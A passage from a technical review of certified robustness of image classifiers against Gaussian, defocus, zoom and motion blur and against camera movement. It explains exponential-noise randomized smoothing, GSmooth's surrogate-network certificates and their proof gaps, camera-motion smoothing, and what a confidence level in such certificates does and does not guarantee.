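For Gaussian pixel noise, ξ(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), and the condition reduces to the radius of Cohen and colleagues. For blur, we still have to choose the distribution of S.

### The exponential case

Blur strengths can't be negative, because a blur of strength −4 would have to undo a blur of strength 4 and restore the lost detail. A Gaussian distribution centred on zero is unsuitable because half of its values are negative. Li and colleagues considered three alternatives: a uniform distribution between 0 and some maximum, a folded Gaussian (a bell curve with its negative half flipped to the positive side), and an exponential distribution.

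An exponential distribution with mean m has density (1/m)e^(−z/m) for strengths z ≥ 0. Small strengths are the most common. Half of all draws fall below 0.69m, and a fraction e^(−s/m) exceeds any given strength s. The certificate follows in five steps.

1. After the attack every strength is at least s, and the density at z is (1/m)e^(−(z−s)/m). Below s it is zero.
2. Dividing the density after the attack by the density before it gives 0 for strengths below s and the constant e^(s/m) for strengths above s.
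3. In the worst case for A, as many of its votes as possible come from strengths below s, because they all disappear after the attack. That range holds a share 1 − e^(−s/m) of the original votes. The rest of A's votes, pA − 1 + e^(−s/m), come from above s, and the attack multiplies their weight by e^(s/m). Hence ξ(pA) = e^(s/m)(pA − 1 + e^(−s/m)) = 1 − e^(s/m)(1 − pA). If pA is too small to fill the range below s, ξ(pA) is zero and there is no certificate.
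4. The same calculation for the classes other than B gives ξ(1 − pB) = 1 − e^(s/m)pB.
5. Putting both into the general condition gives 2 − e^(s/m)(1 − pA + pB) > 1, so e^(s/m)(1 − pA + pB) must be less than 1.

Taking natural logarithms, the answer stays the same for every blur with

s < −m ln(1 − pA + pB).

The appendix to *TSS* gives the same bound in terms of the rate λ = 1/m.

The procedure for turning votes into a certificate is the same as CERTIFY, but with random blurs in place of random noise and this formula in place of σΦ⁻¹(pA). If the leading class again gets 99,000 of 100,000 votes, the lower bound on pA is 0.989 when α = 0.001. Assigning all the remaining probability to a single rival gives pB = 0.011, so 1 − pA + pB = 0.022. With a mean strength of m = 10, the certified strength is −10 × ln(0.022), or about 38 squared pixels, which corresponds to a kernel radius of about 6.2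 pixels. A unanimous vote would certify a strength of about 89, the most that 100,000 copies can give with this m.

### How tight the bound is

The exponential distribution is memoryless, so if we discard all draws below s, the remaining ones are distributed like fresh draws with s added to each. The copies of the attacked picture therefore have the same distribution of blur strengths as the original's copies that are blurrier than s. So A loses its majority on the attacked picture only if the base classifier rejects A on at least half of those blurrier copies, which make up a share e^(−s/m) of all the original's copies. If fewer than half that share of all votes on the original's copies went against A, its majority is safe, even if all of those votes came from copies blurrier than s.

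A real network probably makes many of its errors on the most heavily blurred copies, since heavier blur makes a picture harder to recognise. Suppose the base classifier returns A on every copy up to strength 45.1 and B on every copy beyond it. With m = 10, this gives pA = 0.989 and a certified strength of 38.2. The smoothed classifier's answer also changes at 38.2, because half the copies are then past 45.1. The bound is therefore exact for a classifier that always fails beyond some level of blur.

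The paper's definition of ξ, given with the general theorem, omits the requirement that the worst-case region hold no more than a share p of the original votes, though the proof and the exponential derivation both include it. Without this requirement, the limit in this example would be 45.1, where the answer has already changed.

### Comparing the three distributions

The table gives the certified strength for each distribution, calculated from the formulas of Li and colleagues. All three distributions have a standard deviation of 1, and all votes that don't go to A go to B.

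| Vote share pA | Uniform | Folded Gaussian | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 0.90 | 1.39 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| 0.99 | 1.70 | 3.15 | 3.91 |
| 0.999 | 1.73 | 4.34 | 6.21 |

Exponential noise gives the smallest certificate when the vote is close and by far the largest when it is nearly unanimous. Uniform noise can't certify more than half its range. If the attack shifts the blur strengths further than that, most of the copies are blurrier than any in the original vote, so that vote gives no information about them. The folded Gaussian has no such limit, but its tail falls off faster than the exponential's, so a shift makes the strongest blurs many times more common. With exponential noise of mean m, a shift of s makes every strength above s more common by the same factor, e^(s/m).

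The comparison assumes that the base classifier gets the same vote share under each distribution, which may not hold for a trained network. Li and colleagues therefore also compared the three distributions experimentally, using equal variances and the same training settings. Exponential noise gave the largest average certified strength on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Certified accuracy under blur

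For the main experiment, they trained each base classifier on randomly blurred pictures, drawing the blur strengths from the same exponential distribution as in the vote. They also penalised the classifier for giving different answers on differently blurred copies of the same picture. On ImageNet, they started from an existing ResNet-50 and needed only two more passes through the training data. They then certified 500 test pictures from each dataset, using 100,000 blurred copies per picture and α = 0.001.

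To see how far true robustness might exceed the guarantee, the researchers also attacked the smoothed classifiers and undefended networks of the same design. One attack tried 100 random blur strengths, favouring those near the ends of the allowed range. Another started from 100 such strengths and adjusted each over ten rounds to increase the network's error. A picture counted as correct only if the classifier labelled it correctly at every strength the attack tried. The table gives the results in per cent, using the stronger attack in each case.

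| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest blur strength s | 36 | 16 | 36 |
| Mean strength m of the random blur | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Certified accuracy | 90.6 | 63.6 | 51.6 |
| Smoothed classifier under attack | 91.2 | 65.8 | 52.6 |
| Undefended network under attack | 12.2 | 3.4 | 8.2 |
| Smoothed classifier, sharp pictures | 96.8 | 76.2 | 59.2 |
| Undefended network, sharp pictures | 98.6 | 88.6 | 74.4 |

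On ImageNet, Gaussian blur reduces an undefended network's accuracy from 74.4% to 8.2%, while the smoothed classifier provably keeps 51.6%. Li and colleagues believe they were the first to certify robustness to Gaussian blur.

The certified accuracy is also close to the accuracy under attack. The two differ by one percentage point on ImageNet (5 pictures out of 500) and by 11 pictures on CIFAR-10. With pixel noise, the certified radius can fall well short of the distance at which an attack succeeds. The gap is smaller for blur because blur has only one parameter, which a hundred attack attempts cover fairly thoroughly, and because the worst case in the proof resembles the way networks fail in practice.

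The effect of a given blur strength depends on the size of the image. A kernel radius of 6 pixels is a modest blur on a photograph 224 pixels wide, but the kernel's bell curve is about 14 pixels across at half its height, which is half the width of a 28-pixel MNIST digit. If a camera's resolution doubles, the same smear of light covers twice as many pixels and its strength s is four times as large, so an operator would have to take the camera into account when choosing m.

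### The cost in ordinary accuracy

On sharp pictures, the smoothed classifier is less accurate than the undefended network by 1.8 percentage points on MNIST, 12.4 on CIFAR-10 and 15.2 on ImageNet. Li and colleagues report no apparent loss of ordinary accuracy for resolvable transformations. This is roughly right for brightness changes, where the ImageNet loss is 2.2 points, but it doesn't fit their figures for blur.

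Choosing m involves the same kind of trade-off as choosing σ. Three values of m were tried on ImageNet. The second column of the table gives the vote share the formula requires for a certificate at s = 36.

| Mean strength m | Vote share needed | Certified accuracy at s ≤ 36 | Accuracy on sharp pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.96% | 0.0% | 63.4% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 51.6% | 59.2% |
| 20 | 91.7% | 48.4% | 53.2% |

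With m = 5, the base classifier would have to be almost perfect on the blurred copies, and no picture reached the required share. With m = 20, the requirement is much easier to meet, but the heavier blur reduces accuracy so much that fewer pictures can be certified. Even at the mildest setting, the classifier's accuracy on sharp pictures is 11 points lower than the undefended network's.

Protection declines gradually beyond the strength chosen for the test. With m = 10, certified accuracy on ImageNet falls from 51.6% at s = 36 to 50.0% at s = 40 and 48.8% at s = 44. Certifying an ImageNet picture took 45.7 seconds on average on a single graphics processor, and the smaller pictures in the other two datasets took less time.

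### Certifying a picture that is already blurred

A certificate for pixel noise works in both directions. If a system certifies a radius R around a disturbed picture and the clean original lies within that radius, both pictures get the same answer. A blur certificate, however, covers only blurrier versions of the received picture, because blurring it further never restores the sharp original.

The experiments compute certificates for sharp test pictures. These certificates show that about half of such pictures would still get the correct answer after any blur up to the limit. But a deployed system may receive a picture that someone has already blurred, and running the procedure on it doesn't establish what the answer would have been for the original.

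The exponential distribution's lack of memory gives only a weak guarantee about the original when an attacker has already blurred the received picture, because the system has no access to the original's lightly blurred copies, which can make up most of its vote. If the attacker blurred the original by s, a share e^(−s/m) of the original's random copies follow the same distribution as the copies of the received picture. The vote share of A on the original is therefore at least e^(−s/m)pA, where pA is its share on the received picture. This bound is above one half only if s < m ln(2pA). With m = 10 and pA = 0.989, the limit is about 6.8 squared pixels, compared with 38 for further blurring.

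The individual guarantee of Fischer and colleagues covers this situation for the transformations they studied. Their procedure starts from a picture that someone may already have transformed within a stated limit, and certifies that the network gives the same answer as it would for the original. Li and colleagues left this guarantee out of their comparison because their own method certifies something different.

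### Blur together with other changes

An out-of-focus camera may also be slightly misaligned or badly exposed, which a certificate for blur alone does not cover. Li and colleagues therefore also certified blur combined with translation, brightness and contrast. The combined transformation is still resolvable, and the order of blur, translation and the brightness–contrast step does not matter as long as the program fills the gap left by a translation with a mirror image of the picture's edge.

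When the combined transformation is applied twice, the blur, translation and contrast parameters add, but the brightness parameters do not. Changing contrast and brightness turns each pixel value x into e^k · (x + b), where k sets the contrast and b the brightness. Applying this with (k₁, b₁) and then (k₂, b₂) gives contrast k₁ + k₂ and brightness b₁ + b₂e^(−k₁). An attacker's contrast change therefore rescales the random brightness shift that the smoothed classifier applies afterwards. The proof allows for this by first lowering pA to the smallest value it could have with the rescaled shifts.

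The random blur is still exponential, and the other random changes are Gaussian. Their effects combine in a single condition on the lowered vote share:

pA > 1 − e^(−s/m)(1 − Φ(D)).

D is the combined size of the attacker's other changes. It is calculated by dividing each change by the standard deviation of the corresponding random change, then taking the square root of the sum of the squares. The condition reduces to pA > Φ(D), as for Gaussian noise, when there is no blur, and to the exponential bound when blur is the only change. For example, a blur of s = 10 with m = 5 requires a vote share of 93.2% on its own, other changes with D = 0.9 require 81.6%, and the two together require 97.5%.

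On ImageNet, the limits were s = 10 for blur, 10 pixels for translation, and 20% for brightness and contrast changes. On CIFAR-10, they were s = 1, 5 pixels and 10%. MNIST had the same limits as CIFAR-10 for translation, brightness and contrast, but the paper gives its blur limit as 1 in some tables and 5 in others. The results are again in per cent.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
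| Certified accuracy | 90.2 | 58.2 | 32.8 |
| Smoothed classifier under attack | 97.0 | 67.8 | 47.4 |
| Undefended network under attack | 0.4 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Smoothed classifier, undisturbed pictures | 98.2 | 77.6 | 61.6 |

The ImageNet certificate now covers about a third of the pictures, although the blur limit is much lower than before. The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack has grown from 1 percentage point to almost 15. Some pictures in that gap may be robust even though the method can't prove it. Others may be misclassified under a combination of parameters that the attacks missed, which is more likely when there are five parameters to search instead of one.

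None of these combinations includes arbitrary pixel changes. If someone blurs a picture and then changes one pixel by a single grey level, the result is generally no longer an exact blur of the original, so the blur certificate doesn't apply to it. Li and colleagues did certify combinations that include arbitrary pixel changes up to an ℓ2 size of 0.05, to represent an attacker who carries out the transformation imprecisely. They did this for rotation and scaling with brightness, but not for blur.

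Rotation and scaling need a different method, because interpolation prevents these changes from composing exactly. The method rotates the picture to many closely spaced angles and uses ordinary pixel noise to certify an ℓ2 radius around each result. A separate calculation bounds how far the picture can move between neighbouring angles. If that distance is always smaller than the radius, the certificate covers every angle in the range. On ImageNet this certified 30.4% of pictures for rotations of up to 30°, this time against any choice of angle, but it took about 2,400 seconds per picture, about fifty times as long as blur.

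The efficient method requires a resolvable transformation. For this reason, *GSmooth* (2022), a later paper on the same problem, describes both this work and that of Fischer and colleagues as limited to simple transformations that are easy to analyse. It says that scalable methods were still missing for most complex, non-resolvable transformations.

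## Can defocus, zoom and motion blur be certified in the same way?

The certificate for Gaussian blur depends on the fact that two Gaussian blurs in a row equal one stronger Gaussian blur. Much of the blur in real photographs has a different shape and doesn't combine this way. *GSmooth*, by Hao, Ying and colleagues, offers certificates for some of these blurs, but the certificates depend on quantities that the method estimates rather than proves.

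### How cameras blur pictures

Defocus blur occurs when a lens set to the wrong distance spreads the light from each point over a small disc. Unlike a Gaussian kernel, this disc has nearly uniform brightness and a sharp edge. In motion blur, each point leaves a streak while the shutter is open, and the light is spread evenly along the streak if the speed is constant.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, say zoom blur occurs when a camera moves rapidly towards an object. The object grows in the picture during the exposure, so points near the edge blur into long streaks pointing away from the centre, while the centre stays fairly sharp. Rotational blur occurs when the camera turns about its line of sight, and its streaks are arcs around the centre. In both blurs, the streaks vary with position, so no single kernel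 describes the whole picture.

### Why two smears don't make one

Take a row of pixels with one bright dot:

0, 0, 0, 90, 0, 0, 0

A motion blur three pixels long replaces each pixel with the plain average of itself and its two neighbours:

0, 0, 30, 30, 30, 0, 0

Applying the same blur again gives:

0, 10, 20, 30, 20, 10, 0

A single motion blur five pixels long would have given 0, 18, 18, 18, 18, 18, 0. One motion blur always spreads the dot evenly, so no length of blur produces the peaked row. The same is true of defocus, because blurring with one flat disc and then another gives a kernel with a peak, which no single flat disc can match.

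This breaks the argument for Gaussian blur, which relied on every random copy of an attacked picture also being a possible copy of the original, so that the vote on the original gave information about the attacked picture. If an attacker smears the picture by three pixels and the smoothed classifier smears it by three more, the base classifier receives a picture that the original never produces at any blur length. The vote on the original therefore does not limit how the base classifier labels that picture.

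Two smears along the same line give the same result in either order. *GSmooth* remarks that its theorem for simple transformations covers any transformation with this property, but the example shows that the combined blur must also belong to the same family. The paper's experiments don't depend on this remark, because they treat defocus, zoom and rotational blur as non-resolvable.

### Imitating the blur with a network

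Hao and colleagues first train a second neural network, the surrogate, to imitate one type of blur. They generate many randomly blurred pictures and train the surrogate to reproduce them from the sharp picture and the blur strength θ. The surrogate has a fixed form:

blurred picture ≈ H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)).

F₁ turns the blur strength into a long list of numbers, F₂ turns the picture x into a list of the same length, and H turns the sum of the two lists into a picture. H is a U-Net, a standard network for converting one image into another, and F₁ and F₂ are much simpler. The picture and the blur strength are combined only by this addition, so the effect of a change in strength is easy to calculate.

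The smoothed classifier then votes on random copies, as before, but the copies now vary in both the blur strength θ, with standard deviation σ₁, and Gaussian noise θ′, with standard deviation σ₂. The procedure adds θ′ to every number in the inner sum, so the base classifier labels pictures of the form H(F₁(θ) + θ′ + F₂(x)).

The second noise, θ′, covers the part of the attack that doesn't compose. Suppose the attacker has blurred the picture by strength ξ and then increases ξ by a tiny amount h. The list that F₂ computes from the attacked picture changes by v·h, where v is the list's rate of change with ξ. If the blur composed perfectly, this would be the same as increasing the random strength θ by h. Hao and colleagues use a linear F₁, so increasing θ by h moves the inner sum by a·h, where a is a fixed list of numbers. The two changes differ by (v − a)h. Random blur strength alone can't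 account for this difference, but θ′ can, because it spreads the inner sum in every direction.

The attacker's small step thus has the same effect as shifting θ by h and θ′ by (v − a)h. Measured in standard deviations, the combined shift is h times the square root of 1/σ₁² + ‖v − a‖²/σ₂². Let M* be the largest value this root takes for any attack strength in the allowed range:

M* = max √(1/σ₁² + ‖v − a‖²/σ₂²).

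The answer then stays the same for every attack strength up to

R = (1/(2M*)) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The formula takes half the leading class's advantage over the runner-up, measured in standard deviations, and divides it by the fastest rate at which the attacker can reduce it. When the blur composes perfectly, v equals a, M* is 1/σ₁, and the formula is the same as for Gaussian noise, with σ₁ in place of σ.

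For example, let pA = 0.99, pB = 0.01 and σ₁ = 0.5. A blur that composes perfectly would get a radius of 1.16. If ‖v − a‖ is 0.3 and σ₂ is 0.2, M* rises from 2 to 2.5 and the radius falls to 0.93. With σ₂ = 0.1, M* is 3.6 and the radius is 0.65. More inner noise therefore enlarges the radius for a given vote, but it also damages the images and reduces the top class's share of the vote. Hao and colleagues tried sixteen combinations of σ₁ and σ₂ for rotational blur on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy ranged from 16% to 48%, and moderate values of both did best.

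### Certified accuracy for non-Gaussian blurs

The experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a set of small colour pictures in a hundred classes. The base classifier was a 110-layer ResNet. Certified accuracies are in per cent:

| Blur | Radius R | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotational | 10 | 95.9 | 39.7 | 27.2 |
| Defocus | 5 | 89.2 | 25.0 | 13.1 |
| Zoom | 0.5 | 93.9 | 44.6 | 14.2 |

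Each radius is on its own scale, so the rows don't show which blur is hardest to certify. The paper gives no units for the radii. If the defocus radius is the radius of the disc in pixels, the disc is about a third as wide as a CIFAR image, which would help explain the low figures.

None of the earlier methods in the comparison could certify defocus, zoom or motion blur. For Gaussian blur, which composes, Hao and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 67.4% on CIFAR-10, against 63.6% for the method of Li and colleagues. For rotations of up to 10°, which don't compose because of interpolation, their general method gets 65.6%, against 70.6% for Li and colleagues, whose method uses an error bound designed for rotation.

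To judge the benefit, they also attacked the smoothed classifier and an undefended network on CIFAR-10. The attack adjusts the transformation to increase the classifier's error, averaging over its random copies. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Blur | Certified | Smoothed, under attack | Undefended, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 67.4 | 68.1 | 3.4 |
| Rotational | 39.7 | 45.0 | 33.1 |
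| Defocus | 25.0 | 25.5 | 16.6 |

Smoothing helps greatly against Gaussian blur but only modestly against the other two. An undefended network already withstands the rotational attack on a third of the pictures, and smoothing certifies about 40%. For defocus, three quarters of the pictures have no certificate, and the classifier gets nearly all of those wrong under attack, so a tighter proof would certify few more pictures without a better classifier.

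### The surrogate's error

The radius R applies to the surrogate's version of the blur, not to the real blur from a badly focused lens. *GSmooth* has a separate theorem for the real blur. If the surrogate's picture is always within an ℓ2 distance η of the correctly blurred one, the radius is more than R(1 − Kη), where the constant K depends on the surrogate's layers and not on the classifier.

Hao and colleagues state that their published results include this correction, but neither the paper nor its appendices give a value for η or K, or a procedure for finding a guaranteed upper limit on η. Training pictures with random blurs can show that the error is usually small, but the theorem requires it to be small at every strength in the range, including strengths the researchers never tried.

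The proof in the appendix also has a gap. Its last step requires integrating by parts twice, which would bring in the second derivative of the noise distribution, but the final bound contains only the first derivative. The proof gives no formula for K, only an assertion that a suitable K exists.

A sound correction looks possible. If F₂ magnifies any change in a picture by at most a factor L, an error of η moves the inner sum by at most Lη, which is Lη/σ₂ standard deviations of the inner noise. One could subtract this amount each time the surrogate replaces the real blur, before dividing by M*. This would require proven upper bounds on L and η.

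### Finding the largest M*

M* must be the true maximum over the whole range of attack strengths. For transformations with few parameters, the appendix describes searching the range for the largest value, using an iterative method to compute the size of v − a at each point. This iterative step maximises a length, so it isn't the simple convex optimisation problem described in the appendix, and a search that stops early returns too small a value.

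Any search can also miss a peak between the strengths it tries. Because R is inversely proportional to M*, a missed peak makes the certified radius too large. If the true M* is 20% higher than the value found, a defocus certificate for strength 5 is valid only up to about 4.2.

Defocus and zoom blur each have a single strength, so a fine grid of strengths and a bound on how fast v changes between grid points could rule this out, much as Li and colleagues did for rotation angles. *GSmooth* doesn't report such a bound.

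These gaps matter because α covers only the chance of an unlucky sample of votes. If M* is too low or the surrogate's error is larger than assumed, the radius can be wrong on every run, and more random copies won't correct it. The guarantee for the real blur therefore holds only if the values used for M*, η and K are valid, in which case the certificate is wrong with probability at most α. The paper doesn't report α or the number of copies per picture, so even this conditional guarantee has no stated confidence.

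The attacks provide some evidence that the errors are small in practice. If many certificates were false, a strong attack might push accuracy below the certified figure, but accuracy stayed above that figure for all seven transformations that Hao and colleagues attacked. For defocus, however, the margin is half a percentage point, and an attack can miss a harmful strength just as a search for M* can miss a peak.

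### Motion blur on the corruption benchmarks

*GSmooth* contains no certificate for motion blur, only a test on CIFAR-10-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich created this benchmark alongside ImageNet-C, which applies 15 common kinds of damage to ImageNet test pictures, each at five levels of severity. Four of the 15 are blurs (defocus, motion, zoom and frosted glass). Both benchmarks measure average accuracy on damage not designed to fool the classifier.

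The standard ResNet-50 loses much of its advantage over AlexNet, a network from 2012, when pictures are blurred. It makes 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean ImageNet pictures, but between 75% and 89% as many on the four types of blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite an earlier experiment in which networks trained on one type of blur did not generalise to the others, so a classifier smoothed for Gaussian blur may not cope with motion blur.

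Hao and colleagues compared their classifier on part of CIFAR-10-C with that of Li and colleagues and with AugMix, a training method that gives no certificates. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Blur | AugMix | Li and colleagues | GSmooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 67.4 | 75.8 | 76.0 |
| Defocus | 72.2 | 75.6 | 76.8 |
| Zoom | 70.8 | 75.2 | 77.1 |
| Motion | 68.6 | 70.2 | 70.5 |

On motion blur the three differ by less than two points, and the general method has almost no advantage over smoothing for simpler transformations. The defocus figure of 76.8% is about three times the certified accuracy of 25.0%. The benchmark's severity levels may not match the certified range, but a gap this large shows that a good average is weak evidence of good worst-case performance.

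*A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing Under Common Corruptions* found a related weakness in classifiers smoothed with pixel noise. Their certificates are vulnerable to low-frequency damage to test pictures, which changes broad areas of a picture gradually, as weather does.

Smoothing could certify one artificial kind of motion blur without a surrogate. If the weights along the streak follow a bell curve, two blurs in the same direction combine into one, and the exponential formula for Gaussian blur applies. But a camera moving at constant speed spreads light evenly along the streak, so this certificate wouldn't cover ordinary motion blur.

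### A moved camera

Several papers certify robustness to "camera motion", meaning a change of viewpoint between sharp pictures. Motion blur is a different problem because the camera moves during the exposure, so the picture is roughly the average of all the views the camera passes through. A classifier can label every one of those views correctly and still mislabel their average.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, take a vote over predictions from random camera positions and angles. They compute the picture from each viewpoint using a dense three-dimensional map of the scene made of coloured points. Two successive camera moves are equivalent to a single move, and they render each picture afresh from the map, so the transformation is resolvable and avoids the interpolation error of rotating a flat picture twice.

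For camera movement along one axis, the radius formula is the same as for pixel noise, with σ in metres or degrees. If σ is 0.1 m and the top class gets 84% of the votes, with the rest going to one rival, the prediction is certified for movements of up to 0.1 m. Hu and colleagues simulated scenes with 20 household objects, each on a table in a room three metres square. They used 1,000 random camera positions per test view, at 99% confidence, and certified 81.7% of the test views for movements of up to 0.1 m towards or away from the object, and 88.3% for turns of up to 7° about the line of sight.

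The need for a map limits practical use, because a robot in an unfamiliar building won't have one. The researchers also tried smoothing on a real robot arm, taking the vote over ten nearby camera positions. This raised accuracy under small movements by between 0.1 and 3.5 percentage points, depending on the axis, but they didn't certify the results.

Rendering a thousand views for each certificate is also slow. In *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) render views only at evenly spaced positions and use ordinary pixel noise to certify an ℓ2 radius around each view. They then prove that every view between two neighbouring positions falls within at least one of the two radii.

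The proof uses the fact that each pixel shows the nearest point of the scene in its direction, so its value stays constant until a different point becomes the nearest. If the positions are close enough together, every pixel in an intermediate view has the value it has in one of the two neighbouring views. If the ℓ2 distance between those neighbours is D, the squared distances from the intermediate view to the two neighbours add up to D², so the smaller distance is at most D/√2. The certificate holds if D/√2 is below the certified radius.

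*GSmooth* lacks this kind of bound between samples. The 2023 paper reports about 80% certified accuracy with 30% of the rendered views. A variant needs only one view with depth information instead of the complete map.

Later research has treated changes of viewpoint and motion blur separately. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) represents disturbances as mixtures of example images, which can include motion blur and lens dust, but leaves changes of viewpoint to future work. *General Lipschitz* (2023) is a smoothing method for combinations of transformations, but they must still be resolvable. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) extends the work on moved cameras from labels to a robot's actions.

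Sampling currently handles much larger camera movements than methods that don't use it. The moved-camera benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) uses movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre, one ten-thousandth of the 0.1 m above. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026), which proposes a proof without sampling, still describes robustness to camera motion as an open problem.

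The table compares the sampling methods for blur and camera movement.

| Disturbance | Method | Largest dataset | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | Li and colleagues: random blur strength | ImageNet | Probabilistic, α = 0.001 |
| Rotational, defocus and zoom blur | *GSmooth*: surrogate network with inner noise | CIFAR-100 | Probabilistic only if M* and the correction for surrogate error are valid; α not stated |
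| Motion blur (smear) | *GSmooth*: test only | CIFAR-10-C | None |
| Moved camera | Hu and colleagues, 2022: random camera positions | Simulated rooms, 20 objects | Probabilistic, 99% confidence; needs a 3D map |
| Moved camera | Hu and colleagues, 2023: pixel noise at spaced positions | Simulated rooms, 20 objects | Probabilistic, with a proved bound between positions |

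## What does the confidence level promise?

A certificate issued with α = 0.001 has 99.9% confidence, a figure that is easy to mistake for a different promise. Suppose a system certifies a photograph of a road sign for every Gaussian blur up to s = 36. Three statements about this certificate sound much alike:

- With 99.9% confidence, no blur up to that strength changes the answer.
- At least 99.9% of random blurs up to that strength leave the answer unchanged.
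- The answer is correct with probability 99.9%.

In randomized smoothing, α covers only the random copies that the procedure draws, so the method supports only the statement that no blur changes the answer. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) uses "probabilistic" in this sense.

The confidence level also does not indicate whether the label is right. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports a smoothing experiment on ImageNet with 95% confidence and an ℓ2 radius of 0.14. It certified 70.1% of the pictures, but only 56.1% were both certified and correctly labelled, so one in five certificates covered a wrong label.

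The confidence level describes the procedure before it runs. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, notes that a confidence interval guarantees nothing about an individual estimate once it has been computed. Suppose someone submits 10,000 pictures, none of which is robust at the required radius. With α = 0.001, the procedure may certify up to 10 of them on average, and all of those certificates would be false. α limits the share of runs that produce a false certificate, which can be much smaller than the share of issued certificates that are false.

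### Guarantees about random disturbances

Some methods deliberately aim at the statement about random disturbances, which is useful when accidents are the only concern. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, obtain it for pixel noise without any sampling. They start from an existing deterministic method that bounds the network's lead, meaning the score of its chosen class minus that of a rival. For small changes δᵢ to the pixels, the method proves that

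lead ≥ μ + Σ aᵢδᵢ,

where μ is the value of the bound for the undisturbed picture and the weights aᵢ come from the network. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to e pushes every pixel in its harmful direction and lowers the bound by eΣ|aᵢ|. Independent random changes partly cancel. If they are symmetric around zero and no larger than e, the probability that they use up the whole lead is at most

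exp(−μ² / (2e²Σaᵢ²)).

For example, if the weights of 784 pixels all have size 1 and μ = 78.4, an attacker can bring the bound to zero with e = 0.1. With random noise, e must reach 0.65 before the formula allows even a 1 in 10,000 chance of this.

The measured gains were smaller, probably because the linear bound must hold over the whole range of noise and loosens as that range grows. On a two-layer MNIST network, the certified change per pixel rose from 0.032, which holds for every disturbance, to 0.056, which holds for 99.99% of random ones. On a five-layer CIFAR-10 network, it rose from 0.0023 to 0.0026. Weng and colleagues call the 99.99% a "confidence", although it is a share of random disturbances and their method has no sampling error. Their experiments don't include blur.

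*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) also bounds such probabilities without sampling. The method divides the possible inputs into boxes, proves for as many boxes as it can that the network behaves safely or unsafely throughout, and adds up the probabilities of the boxes. The resulting bounds on the probability are certain, and splitting the undecided boxes tightens them.

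Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, extended the statement about random disturbances to blur, using sampling. Their method certifies an ordinary network, so it needs no vote when the network is in use:

1. Run the network on the undisturbed picture and take half the gap between its two highest class probabilities. Call this d. If no class probability changes by d or more, the answer stays the same.
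2. Run it on 200 randomly blurred copies and record for each copy the largest change Z in any class probability.
3. Bound the chance that Z reaches d with the Chernoff–Cramér inequality, P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E(e^(tZ))/e^(td), where E is the average over all random blurs. The inequality holds for every positive t, so try 500 values and keep the smallest result.
4. The true average is unknown, so use the average of the 200 copies. To guard against an unlucky sample, repeat the calculation 30 times, take the largest result and divide it by 0.9.

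A picture counts as certified if the final figure is below a chosen limit ε. Pautov and colleagues tested 500 pictures per dataset with Gaussian blur up to a kernel radius of 3 pixels, or s = 9. For comparison, they also counted the pictures that the network labelled correctly at all 20 blur strengths on a grid. The results are in per cent:

| Network | Undisturbed | Correct at all 20 strengths | Certified, ε = 10⁻¹⁰ |
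|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 91.2 | 12.2 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10, trained as for smoothing | 81.1 | 60.4 | 57.2 |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.3 | 78.0 | 68.8 |
| MNIST, trained as for smoothing | 98.4 | 97.8 | 97.8 |

The limit of 10⁻¹⁰ is surprising because the method draws only 6,000 copies per picture. If none of those copies changes the answer, the Clopper–Pearson bound at α = 0.001 shows only that at most 0.12% of random blurs change it. Pautov and colleagues reach a much smaller limit because they use the size of each change in the scores as well as whether the label changed. But they also have to assume that e^(tZ) has a positively skewed distribution whose standard deviation is close to its mean.

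The computed bound can be far too low if this assumption fails. Suppose one random blur in 10,000 changes the label and all the others barely affect the scores. There is a 55% chance that none of the 6,000 copies includes a harmful blur. The computed bound is then practically zero, although the true probability of a label change is 10⁻⁴. Such a network violates the assumption, but the same 6,000 copies aren't enough to verify that the assumption holds.

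### An attacker who chooses the blur

Even when a guarantee about 99.9% of random blurs is valid, the other 0.1% can be harmful. If blur strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 36, the harmful ones might all lie between 35.964 and 36, and an attacker who starts with the strongest permitted blur would succeed immediately. An attacker who instead tries 1,000 blurs at random still has a 63% chance of finding a harmful one.

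Pautov and colleagues appear to have certified at least one picture even though a short search found a change that makes the network mislabel it. For scaling combined with a brightness change, their method certified 10.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures at ε = 10⁻¹⁰ on the ordinary network, but only 10.2% kept the correct label under every change on the test grid. At least one certified picture must therefore have failed on the grid if both figures refer to the same 500 pictures. They leave the worst case to future work and say that researchers should examine the gap between random and worst-case transformations.

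### An hour of video

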